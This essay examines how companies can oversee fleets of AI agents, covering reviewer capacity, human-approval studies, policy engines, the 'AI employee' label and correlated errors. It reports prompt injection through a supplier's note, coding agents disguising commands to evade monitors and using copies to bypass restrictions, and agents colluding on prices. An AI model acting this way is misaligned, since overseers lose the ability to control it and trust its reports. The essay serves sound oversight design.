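A manager's span of control is the number of people or agents that the manager can oversee effectively. Researchers who study robots have a formula for it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give it as

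fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to others. Dividing neglect time by interaction time estimates how many others the operator can attend to, and adding 1 counts the original robot.

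Each of the 500 instances above produces a flag every 150 minutes on average. If an instance works alone for 147 of those minutes and a reviewer spends the other three on its flag, the fan-out is 147 ÷ 3 + 1 = 50. The company would then need 500 ÷ 50 = 10 reviewers working without pause, the same number as before.

The formula makes the same optimistic assumptions as that calculation, and some more. It assumes that requests arrive one at a time, that the operator is never idle while a robot needs help, and that the operator always turns to the right robot. In practice, people solve one hard problem at a time, so a queue forms when several robots need attention at once. Nehme and Cummings describe a corrected formula that adds to the interaction time both the wait in the queue and the wait before the operator realises that a robot needs help. If these waits average two and four minutes respectively,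 the fan-out falls from 50 to 147 ÷ 9 + 1, or about 17.

A drop of this size is realistic. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person controlling several drones, and including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main cause was operators losing track of what the drones were doing. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the arrangement most like an agent fleet.

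Many agents share a model, instructions or a supplier, so they are especially likely to need attention at the same time. Suppose a bad update raises the flag rate from 1% to 5% for half an hour. The 15 reviewers receive 500 flags in that time and can deal with 150, leaving 350. When the rate returns to normal, they can clear only 100 more flags an hour than arrive, so catching up takes three and a half hours without breaks. A flag about a real leak could wait in that queue for hours. The company should pause an agent automatically when its flag rate jumps, instead of relying on reviewers to clear the backlog.

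People also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which the two most common fan-out formulas both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The result fell further below the theoretical maximum as the gap widened between what a robot could do and what its operator thought it could do. An accounts manager who trusts the invoice agent to work alone for a day when it needs a check every hour will supervise it badly, even if the workload looks light.

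Switching between kinds of work also takes time. The wholesaler's reviewers would probably be faster if one handled only invoices and another only customer conversations, but then neither would notice a fault that affects both agents.

Coding agents need far more attention than the 50-to-one figure implies. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people felt comfortable supervising an average of 4.2 of six coding agents, or 5.7 with a dashboard. These figures don't measure how many of the agents' mistakes people caught.

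### How well people review agents' work

The staffing figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a bad action will recognise it. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers often don't.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

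With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also included the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. A display that showed the combined effect of those steps reduced the share to 24%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. This display also made people refuse more legitimate requests, 14% instead of 8%.

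Half of the requests were unsafe, but in a real fleet the share might be one in several hundred. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably miss more of them.

The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best display. At 16 seconds each, one person could clear the company's 200 flags in an hour. The company would think it needed one reviewer instead of ten, and that reviewer might approve over half of the unsafe actions.

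Reviewers' confidence is not a good guide either. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests didn't catch. The participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of those cases. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect. Advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no difference. A company should therefore choose reviewers who know the work itself.

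Visible failures may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, a company that wants planted errors to keep reviewers alert as well as test them should plant them often.

Asking people to review fewer actions may reduce protection only slightly. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven, while people who decided only on the ten actions that a program escalated blocked 54%. But the program escalated all seven, and a real one would miss some.

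A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved two out of three requests. All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them.

Review habits look worse outside the laboratory. Of 16 agent users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read permission prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines, not trust. So 500 approvals in a row are no reason to give an agent more freedom.

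None of these experiments kept people reviewing for a full shift, so the effect of a heavy load is uncertain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates that effect with a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when the reviewer was sent every action.

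More review therefore made the simulated company less safe, because reviewers spent attention on routine requests and had too little left for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody has yet fitted that curve to real people. It is plausible that more review can reduce safety, but a company shouldn't copy the 64% figure.

### How OpenAI passes cases to people

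OpenAI's March 2026 account shows how few cases need to reach people if a program reads everything first. The company's monitoring program for internal coding agents grades anything suspicious by severity and sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. According to Tarre, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest level.

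That is about seven moderate alerts a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, one person could do the work in a morning and spend ten times as long on each case as the reviewers in the calculation above. But this depends completely on the program, because nobody looks at the sessions it passes. OpenAI runs several monitors on every session, including older models, which lowers the chance that a model will overlook or conceal misbehaviour by a copy of itself.

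Since the review starts only after a session ends, it can't prevent an irreversible action. The account also covered only standard internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face came four months later, during a test, so a clean record in everyday work was a poor predictor of what agents would do elsewhere.

### Automatic checks and a budget for violations

A company can also check actions before they happen and involve people only when the risk is high. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found that this was the only approach that promised both security and few interruptions, and that no product had adopted it.

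*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes how a company could check the actions of a whole fleet. A program called a policy engine intercepts each proposed action and applies the company's rules to it. For each rule, the engine calculates the probability that the action would break that rule, based on which agent is acting, what that agent has done so far in the task, what it proposes to do next, and what the engine knows about other agents. The agent's earlier steps matter because reading a customer file or sending an email may be fine on its own, but emailing a stranger straight after reading the file could be a leak.

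If the rules give probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the engine combines them into

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…,

which is the chance that the action breaks at least one rule, provided the violations are independent. With scores of 0.3 for personal data and 0.1 for outside messages, v is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Depending on v, the engine lets the action pass, steers the agent by adding an instruction or asking a person, or blocks the action and ends the task.

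The company then sets a budget, B, for the expected number of violations across the fleet's current tasks. The engine should let agents do as much useful work as possible without exceeding B. With 500 tasks running and B = 0.1, the chance of a violation can average at most 1 in 5,000 per task. If the fleet doubles to 1,000 tasks and B stays the same, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The chief risk officer can therefore control the total risk without approving every new agent's share of it.

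A budget of 0.1 applies only to the tasks running at any one moment, so it is less strict than it sounds. If each task takes ten minutes, the fleet completes 72,000 a day, and about 14 of them would break a rule. Before agreeing to the budget, an officer should ask for it in violations per month. The basic version counts a wrong label and a leaked customer file equally, though a company can give violations different weights.

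The paper's budget counts the score at a task's last step, which could hide an earlier violation. Suppose the customer agent emails an address to the wrong person and then closes the ticket. The paper's example rule against leaks gives a positive score only to actions that send data outside, so closing the ticket scores zero and the leak isn't counted. Counting the highest score in each task would be safer.

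The scheme also assumes that scores are calibrated, so that 70% of actions scored 0.7 really break the rule. Nobody has enough labelled records to check this. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that its scores currently measure severity, not probability. Without calibrated scores, B can't be treated as an estimate of violations.

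Every action also has to go through the engine, and an agent that can write and run code may be able to bypass it. The engine also depends on agents not planning ways around the rules, which the paper calls a reasonable assumption for current agents, but a fragile one. That assumption already looks doubtful, since OpenAI's monitoring caught coding agents disguising commands to get past monitors and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

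The paper contains no experiments, but Hossain and colleagues tested a simpler program that traces where each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43% to 5%. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small benchmark and not a company's live systems.

Automatic checks create their own emergencies. If the policy engine fails, the company has to stop its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them to be the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the checks. Low scores from many rules can also add up. If fifty rules each score an action at 0.01, the combined score is 0.39, which might block an action that no single rule would block. The paper sensibly recommends running new rules for a while without enforcing them.

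### Whether to keep human approval

The case against human approval is that it makes companies feel safer than they are. Reviewers approve many unsafe actions, are confident when they are wrong, and feel in control whether or not they block much. The company can then cite their approval as evidence that it was careful, while the reviewers take the blame.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. People who no longer do a job get worse at noticing when somebody else does it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared for it to fail.

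Attackers can exploit tired reviewers too. In Turan's simulation, when the company escalated nearly everything, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

These are strong arguments against asking people to review everything, but weaker ones against asking them to review a few irreversible acts. A reviewer who misses a quarter of unsafe requests still stops the other three-quarters, and an irreversible act can't be corrected later. People can also notice problems the rules don't cover, such as a Sunday payment request from a supplier who would never send one. In a reply to an American government consultation, Microsoft similarly argued that only higher-impact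 or uncertain actions should go to people.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a company can keep the number of requests low. Suppose one in 1,000 of the large company's actions is irreversible and serious, which makes 20 requests an hour. Five reviewers who spend 70% of their time reviewing could give each request ten minutes, whereas 15 reviewers handling 200 flags an hour have three minutes for each. If the five refused legitimate requests as often as the volunteers with the best display did, they would turn down about three an hour, and someone would have to look at those again. That extra work is acceptable for protecting live databases and large payments.

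Approving an agent's plan instead of each step would further reduce the number of requests. This suits reversible work, but an agent may depart from its plan, so any irreversible step should still need its own approval.

The request should show the user's original instructions, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and whether anyone can undo it. A second reviewer would help with the largest payments. If two reviewers each missed 24% of unsafe requests and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 6%, though in practice they would often miss the same ones.

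Reviewers also need help to stay alert and keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating them, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping their knowledge of the work up to date. Reid and colleagues would also reserve some decisions for people to make unaided, so that they stay in practice. At the wholesaler, the clerks could match one invoice in 50 by hand before seeing the agent's answer. This would take a few hours a week and would also show how often the agent and the clerks disagree.

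## How far an AI agent is like an employee

Some companies openly treat AI agents as a new kind of employee, giving them names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. The comparison is appealing because companies used spending limits, second signatures and spot checks on people long before they had AI agents.

The argument for managing agents like staff is that both are imperfect and both work in the same payment systems, mailboxes and databases. Companies control staff through roles, limits, separation of duties, records and review, so on this argument the same methods should control agents. spinellis.gr's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* similarly says that delegating to an agent resembles delegating to people.

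The first premise is only roughly true, since staff steal and make mistakes even in companies that use all five methods. A more serious problem is that the methods may work on staff because people, unlike agents, fear dismissal, keep the same identity from one month to the next, work at human speed and can explain themselves when a manager questions them. Each method may depend on one of these traits or on none.

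In the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" for agents, because familiar ideas about organisations help people to understand what agents do. But they warn that these words don't imply human-like understanding, and that language models are unreliable in different ways from people. They also point out that a company has more control over the agents it governs than over its staff, because it can change or withdraw any of them without anyone else's consent.

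### Roles and limits

A job description can be rough because the employee fills the gaps with common sense. The wholesaler doesn't need to tell its clerks to query an invoice for 400 tonnes of cement from a supplier of light bulbs. An agent may or may not query it. According to Reid and colleagues, small changes in a prompt's wording can affect what a model does.

An agent's job title can also mislead people about what it can do. A clerk who can reconcile a ledger can almost certainly copy an invoice number, because people who have the harder skill usually have the easier one too. Models' abilities are more uneven. A model may do difficult work well and still invent answers, lose track of a long task or misstate how confident it is. A role is a good way to define what an agent is allowed to do, but to find out what it does reliably, the company has to test it on each task.

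A limit enforced by software works the same way for agents as for staff. A payment system with a $5,000 cap, for example, rejects a $5,001 payment whoever requests it. But many limits on staff are only rules, such as a ban on first-class flights, and staff obey them partly because they could be fired for breaking them. An agent given the same rule in its instructions faces no such penalty, so the company should enforce the rule with a technical block wherever possible.

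Limits designed for people also assume that people work slowly. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* recounts a case described by Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the AI sent over 18,000 people false notices of refunds or cancellations within six hours. A clerk who spent three minutes on each message would have needed over 900 hours, and customers would have complained long before the end. The retailer needed an hourly limit on its AI's emails that it would not need for a clerk.

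### Separation of duties and records

Separation of duties means that no one person controls a whole transaction. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. He could hide them because he also ran the office that settled his trades.

Dividing duties between people deters fraud because a thief needs an accomplice, who also risks prison. It also catches honest mistakes, because the second person may notice what the first one missed. Only the second benefit carries over to agents, and it is weaker if both agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The systems must also be able to tell the agents apart. If the agent that registers new suppliers shares a login with the agent that pays them, the payment system records a single user, as it might have with Leeson. The wholesaler should therefore give each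 agent its own login and have a person confirm new bank accounts.

A manager reading the records of a clerk's work can question the clerk about it, but an instance of an agent usually ends with its task. If the finance director asks the invoice agent in December about a payment made in October, a new instance will answer, possibly running on a newer model, and it can only interpret the log. The log therefore has to include the instructions, documents and model version behind each payment, which is more than a company would normally record for a clerk.

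Questioning an agent is also less useful than questioning an employee. An employee who lies takes a risk, and the manager can ask colleagues what they remember. A model's explanation can be wrong even if nothing in the system is aimed at deception, and Anthropic came to regret relying on Claude's own account of its break-ins.

A company can investigate an agent's decision by restoring the original situation, changing one detail and running the agent again, which is impossible with a person. Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice in 90 of 100 runs when the invoice carries the supplier's logo, and in 5 of 100 when it doesn't. The finance director then knows that the logo matters, even if the agent gives a different explanation.

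### Performance reviews without penalties

A performance review measures how well an employee works, but it also affects how they work, because their pay and career depend on the result. An agent has no pay or career to lose. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), people take care before anything goes wrong because their own future is at stake, while an agent running scientific simulations, for example, might take a shortcut that completes its task but hides evidence the scientists need.

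*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) extends the point to whole jobs. It argues that using agents where somebody must answer for decisions increases the risk of unreliable work, rule breaches and damage to the company's reputation.

AI agents' lack of fear matters less than these papers suggest, because companies use penalties largely to counter motives that agents mostly don't have. Workers have interests of their own and employers can't see everything they do, which economists call the principal-agent problem. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act against their users' wishes because of faults in alignment. The invoice agent, for example, has no relatives whose companies it might favor. But it also has no reputation to protect, which matters in cases that no rule covers, where companies rely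 heavily on their employees' care.

They also rely on employees to object to bad orders, which people often fail to do. In aviation, a difference in rank that discourages junior crew from correcting the captain is called a steep authority gradient. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents could similarly fail to challenge instructions. The wholesaler could test whether the invoice agent objects by sending it an improper order in the finance director's name.

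Agents are easier to measure than staff. The wholesaler can run the invoice agent on 1,000 old invoices in an afternoon, then run it on them again to see whether it gives the same answers. But the results apply only to the version tested. A clerk who has had a good year will probably have another, whereas an agent's results from last year may no longer be a good guide if the supplier has since replaced its model.

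How easily an agent's work can be measured also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues note that programs can check code, but checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer, and there is no correct answer to compare a long-term plan with. Properly reviewing the work of an agent that reads contracts could therefore take up much of the time the agent saves.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee works for limits that software enforces. It also works for roles, separation of duties and records if these are adapted, but it fails for any method that depends on the worker having something to lose.

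### An experiment on the word "employee"

Treating agents as employees can also do harm by changing how carefully people check the agents' work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of the consultancy BCG.

In a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance at private companies, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. These companies were more often large, and more often in technology or finance.

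About a week later, in January 2026, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were the same in every group, but the researchers randomly varied who they said had drafted them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

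The main measure was an accuracy score called F1, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager finds, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that point to real errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A manager who finds four of ten errors and raises one false alarm has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.53.

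The managers also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Nearly everyone asked when no tickets were at stake, so the researchers offered the choice again. This time, managers who asked gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

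The table compares the two AI labels. The figures under "AI employee" are the average for the tool label plus the estimated effect of the change.

| Measure | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | Firms with agents on the chart: AI tool | Firms with agents on the chart: AI employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors found | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
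| Asked for another reviewer, with stakes | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Across all the managers, the employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The label is unlikely to have reduced the average share of errors found by more than about four percentage points.

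Among managers whose firms list agents on a chart, the label lowered their accuracy score by about 16%, raised requests for another reviewer by about 44%, and shifted some of the responsibility from the manager to the AI. The accuracy score did not fall when managers at such firms thought a human employee had drafted the documents. So these managers seem not to have treated an AI employee as a tool to check or as a junior colleague to supervise.

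These figures come from the March 2026 draft. The version published in July also shows a fall of about 16%, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, on the Japanese site HeadTopics, gives 17% for a version with a slightly different title.

Requests for another reviewer rose, but most of the managers who asked had missed more than half of the errors, so asking was usually the right decision. The draft also measures how often managers asked for help when they needed it and refrained when they didn't. At firms with agents on the chart, the employee label raised this share from about half to about two-thirds. The danger is that the second reviewer also feels that the work belongs to somebody else, which the researchers compare to a game of hot potato, according to HeadTopics.

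Managers missed most of the errors under every label. If the wholesaler relies on one hurried reviewer to catch mistakes, changing what it calls the agent will help much less than giving the reviewer more time or a better way to check the work.

### Whether the researchers planned the subgroup in advance

Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, so it matters whether they chose this one beforehand. The public record doesn't show whether they did. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment three days before it began (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*). The public entry lists the three labels, the main outcomes and the plan to balance the groups by field, by how often managers review others' work and by how often they use AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts, or list the division of responsibility as an outcome. Both may be in the full analysis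 plan, which isn't public.

The result is still worth taking seriously. The researchers asked about organisation charts before the experiment, so the labels couldn't have influenced those answers. They also had a plausible theory, that "AI employee" means little to managers whose company has no AI employees. The pattern didn't appear when they split the managers by daily AI use, industry or company size instead.

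That makes four ways of splitting the sample. If the chart made no difference to the label's effect, a gap in accuracy as large as the one in the draft would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the gap in review requests about 0.4% of the time. A common correction for four attempts lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.25%, which the result for review requests meets but the accuracy result does not. The correction is strict, since the researchers presented the other three splits as checks on their result. The evidence for a shift in responsibility is weaker still, and doesn't meet the 5% threshold even without a correction.

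The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 people in it saw each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they didn't decide which companies put agents on their charts. These companies may differ from others in ways nobody measured, so the experiment doesn't show that removing an agent from the chart would make managers more careful.

The three descriptions also differed in more than the label. The managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which might have made it seem more trustworthy. That can't fully explain the effect, because the same description didn't have it at companies without agents on their charts.

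The employee label probably makes some managers less careful in companies that take the idea seriously, but nobody knows by how much. Another team should repeat the experiment with a larger sample of such companies.

### How others reported the result

Many accounts of the experiment omit that it found no average effect. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* applies the 16% and 44% figures to managers in general. It also states that 23% of firms call agents employees, but that figure is the share of managers who said their company listed agents on a chart. Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, also describes less careful checking without limiting it to the subgroup.

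BCG's own summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, added to the confusion. It presents the 18% figure and the shift in responsibility as results from a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup or the result for the full sample.

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that the differences were insignificant overall, but also lists damage to staff's trust and professional identity among the experiment's results. In the draft, that evidence comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders call AI a teammate worried more about their jobs and trusted their company's use of AI less. In the experiment, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. The survey result may simply be because the companies that call AI a teammate are the ones cutting jobs.

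Banning the word "employee" would probably change nothing at most companies, though an officer who has read only the shorter accounts might ban it and expect reviewers to catch a sixth more errors.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible for an error and who can face consequences for it. One manager they interviewed said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Another manager's company has an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong, staff ask why Kevin made a mistake.

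Suppose the wholesaler lists its invoice agent on its organization chart as Penny. Penny pays a forged invoice that the accounts manager had glanced at and approved. The manager feels that Penny made the mistake. But the finance director can't discipline Penny, so either the manager takes blame that seems unfair or nobody takes any. The greater harm is that the manager, expecting to share responsibility with Penny, had less reason to read the invoice carefully.

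In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers who saw the agent labelled an employee assigned it 27% of the responsibility, although it can't bear any. Those who saw it labelled a tool still assigned it 19%. These figures are a rough measure, but most of the misplaced responsibility was there without the word "employee", so a company can't eliminate it just by renaming the agent.

Other research has found that blame can also shift towards people. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI in sensitive decisions, such as lending or hiring, can make the employee seem more responsible than they are. The two findings may be compatible, because the managers in the experiment judged their own responsibility, while colleagues and customers judging someone else may look for a person to blame. In the worst case, a reviewer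 who felt less responsible for the agent's work would still take more of the blame after an accident.

Managers also disagree about who that person should be. In a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, reported by Entrepreneur, about a quarter would hold the employee who used the agent responsible for a serious mistake. Another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the supplier, and about 10% were unsure. If the wholesaler's staff are as divided, each can believe that checking the agent is mainly someone else's job.

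Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should therefore have an owner who answers for its errors. The paper also recommends minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, and rules that stop people from asking for a second review instead of doing their own. These remedies are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them. It had no group of managers who knew in advance that they alone would answer for the agent's mistakes, and any repeat would benefit from adding one.

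### "Digital employees" and what to keep from the idea

Treating agents somewhat like staff has practical advantages. Managers know how to write job descriptions, and IT departments already have procedures for giving new employees a login and taking it away when they leave. A monthly performance review makes somebody look at the results. A senior executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that its agent, which they call Orion to keep the company anonymous, has a job description and performance targets like everyone else on the team.

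The best-known example is the American bank BNY, which has AI agents that it calls digital employees. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the bank had dozens of them, with their own logins and human managers. Some checked payment instructions and others fixed weaknesses in code. Each worked within a particular team, so that none had broad access to the bank's information.

In July 2024 Lattice, an American company that makes human resources software, announced that it would let customers give "digital workers" official employee records, with training, goals, performance measures and a manager. Many human resources professionals objected, and Lattice dropped the plan within days.

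The useful parts of BNY's arrangement don't depend on the word "employee". An agent with its own login leaves a clear record, narrow access limits the damage it can do, and a human manager can answer for it. The experiment tested none of these measures, so it gives no reason to abandon them. Performance reviews are also worth keeping, as long as the company treats them as tests of a particular version of the agent and doesn't expect them to motivate it.

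The case for the label is weaker. Companies hope it will make staff accept AI more readily, but in the experiment it didn't make managers keener to adopt AI tools or learn to use them. It did make them more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points. That benefit is small, and it may not be a benefit at all if comfortable managers check the AI's work less.

The one real advantage of listing an agent on the organisation chart is that directors can see it exists and whom it reports to. An inventory provides the same information without suggesting that the agent is a colleague. If the wholesaler prefers a chart, it could write "invoice matching software, run by the accounts manager" instead of adding a separate box for Penny. This would not be a radical change, since 76% of managers whose firms list agents on a chart said their company also presents AI as a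 tool.

Rewarding owners might work better than renaming agents, because so far owners have mostly faced blame. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered a trial at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees will get credit for their agents through recognition, visibility and chances of promotion. The trial may show whether credit leads people to build better agents, but the wholesaler would also want to know whether it leads them to check the agents' work.

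A company with enough reviewers can test for itself how the label affects checking. For a month, half of the wholesaler's approval screens could read "Penny prepared this payment" and the other half "You are approving a payment prepared with the invoice software". The risk staff would plant the same false invoices in both halves and count how many each group of reviewers caught. Asking the reviewers how carefully they check would be less reliable. In the survey, 66% of managers at firms with agents on the organization chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers, but in the experiment these were the managers whose checking got worse when the AI was called an "employee".

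## How far a group of agents is like a team

Mistakes among a manager's 200 staff are scattered, because people misread different things on different days, and colleagues often notice them. If a company gives the same work to 200 copies of one agent, the copies may make the same mistakes and fail to notice them in each other's work.

### Errors that arrive together

Suppose the wholesaler changes its returns policy, and each of 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of misreading the new rule. On average two will misread it, and the number will vary little from one rule change to the next, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.4. Ten or more employees would misread it only about once in 25,000 rule changes.

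If 200 copies of the customer agent apply the rule, and 1% of the time they all misread it together, the average number of misreadings is still two, but the standard deviation is 200 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 20. On average, one rule change in a hundred goes wrong in every conversation, and the rest cause no errors.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the standard deviation is

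√(200 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 199ρ)).

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between the copies' errors raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to 6.4. An officer then learns no more about the error rate from watching 200 copies than from watching ten independent people.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how similarly copies of an agent can behave. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Repeating a request every fraction of a second works for one agent, but not when all of them do it. When agents shared a job queue and couldn't coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted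 117 out of 2.4 million.

Anthropic expects more variety in real use, because agents will have different backgrounds and contexts. At the wholesaler, each copy deals with a different customer, so errors caused by a customer's odd wording should be nearly independent. But errors caused by the handbook or the model could affect all 200 conversations.

Correlation also weakens sampling. If 200 employees each had a 1% chance of an error on any day, they would make about 60 errors in 30 days, so a clean month would practically rule out that error rate. If 200 copies fail together on 1% of days, they have a 74% chance of a clean month (0.99³⁰). Reading ten times as many transcripts from that month wouldn't reveal the fault. Reviewers need to see more varied situations. But the wholesaler can try the new rule on one copy before it takes effect and learn about all 200, and one correction fixes them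 all.

### Second opinions and different models

Suppose an agent misses 10% of forged invoices, and a second agent that checks its work also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, when each misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If the correlation between the two agents' errors (ρ) is 0.5, 5.5% of forgeries get past both agents, and if it is 1, the second agent adds nothing. A payment that two agents approved may therefore have had little more than one check.

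Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agent it watches, and ideally come from a different family of models. The advice is sensible, but it rests on reasoning about incidents rather than on measured errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Switching to another supplier's model helps, but a company therefore shouldn't multiply the two models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

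Organising the same model differently can help too. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview look for security flaws in two ways. Separate agents, each with its own piece of code, found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266, using about four times as much computing. The group found 12 of the 21, so the separate agents found nine that the group's much longer search missed.

The wholesaler can measure how far its own two checkers' mistakes overlap by planting 100 forged invoices and running both checkers on them. If each misses ten, and eight of those are the same invoices, the second checker catches only two of the ten that got past the first. A checker that looks at different evidence, such as the supplier's payment history instead of the invoice, might do better than one that only runs on a different model.

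Separation of duties also fails if agents with opposing tasks start to cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Separate logins and a ban on messages may therefore not be enough to keep agents independent.

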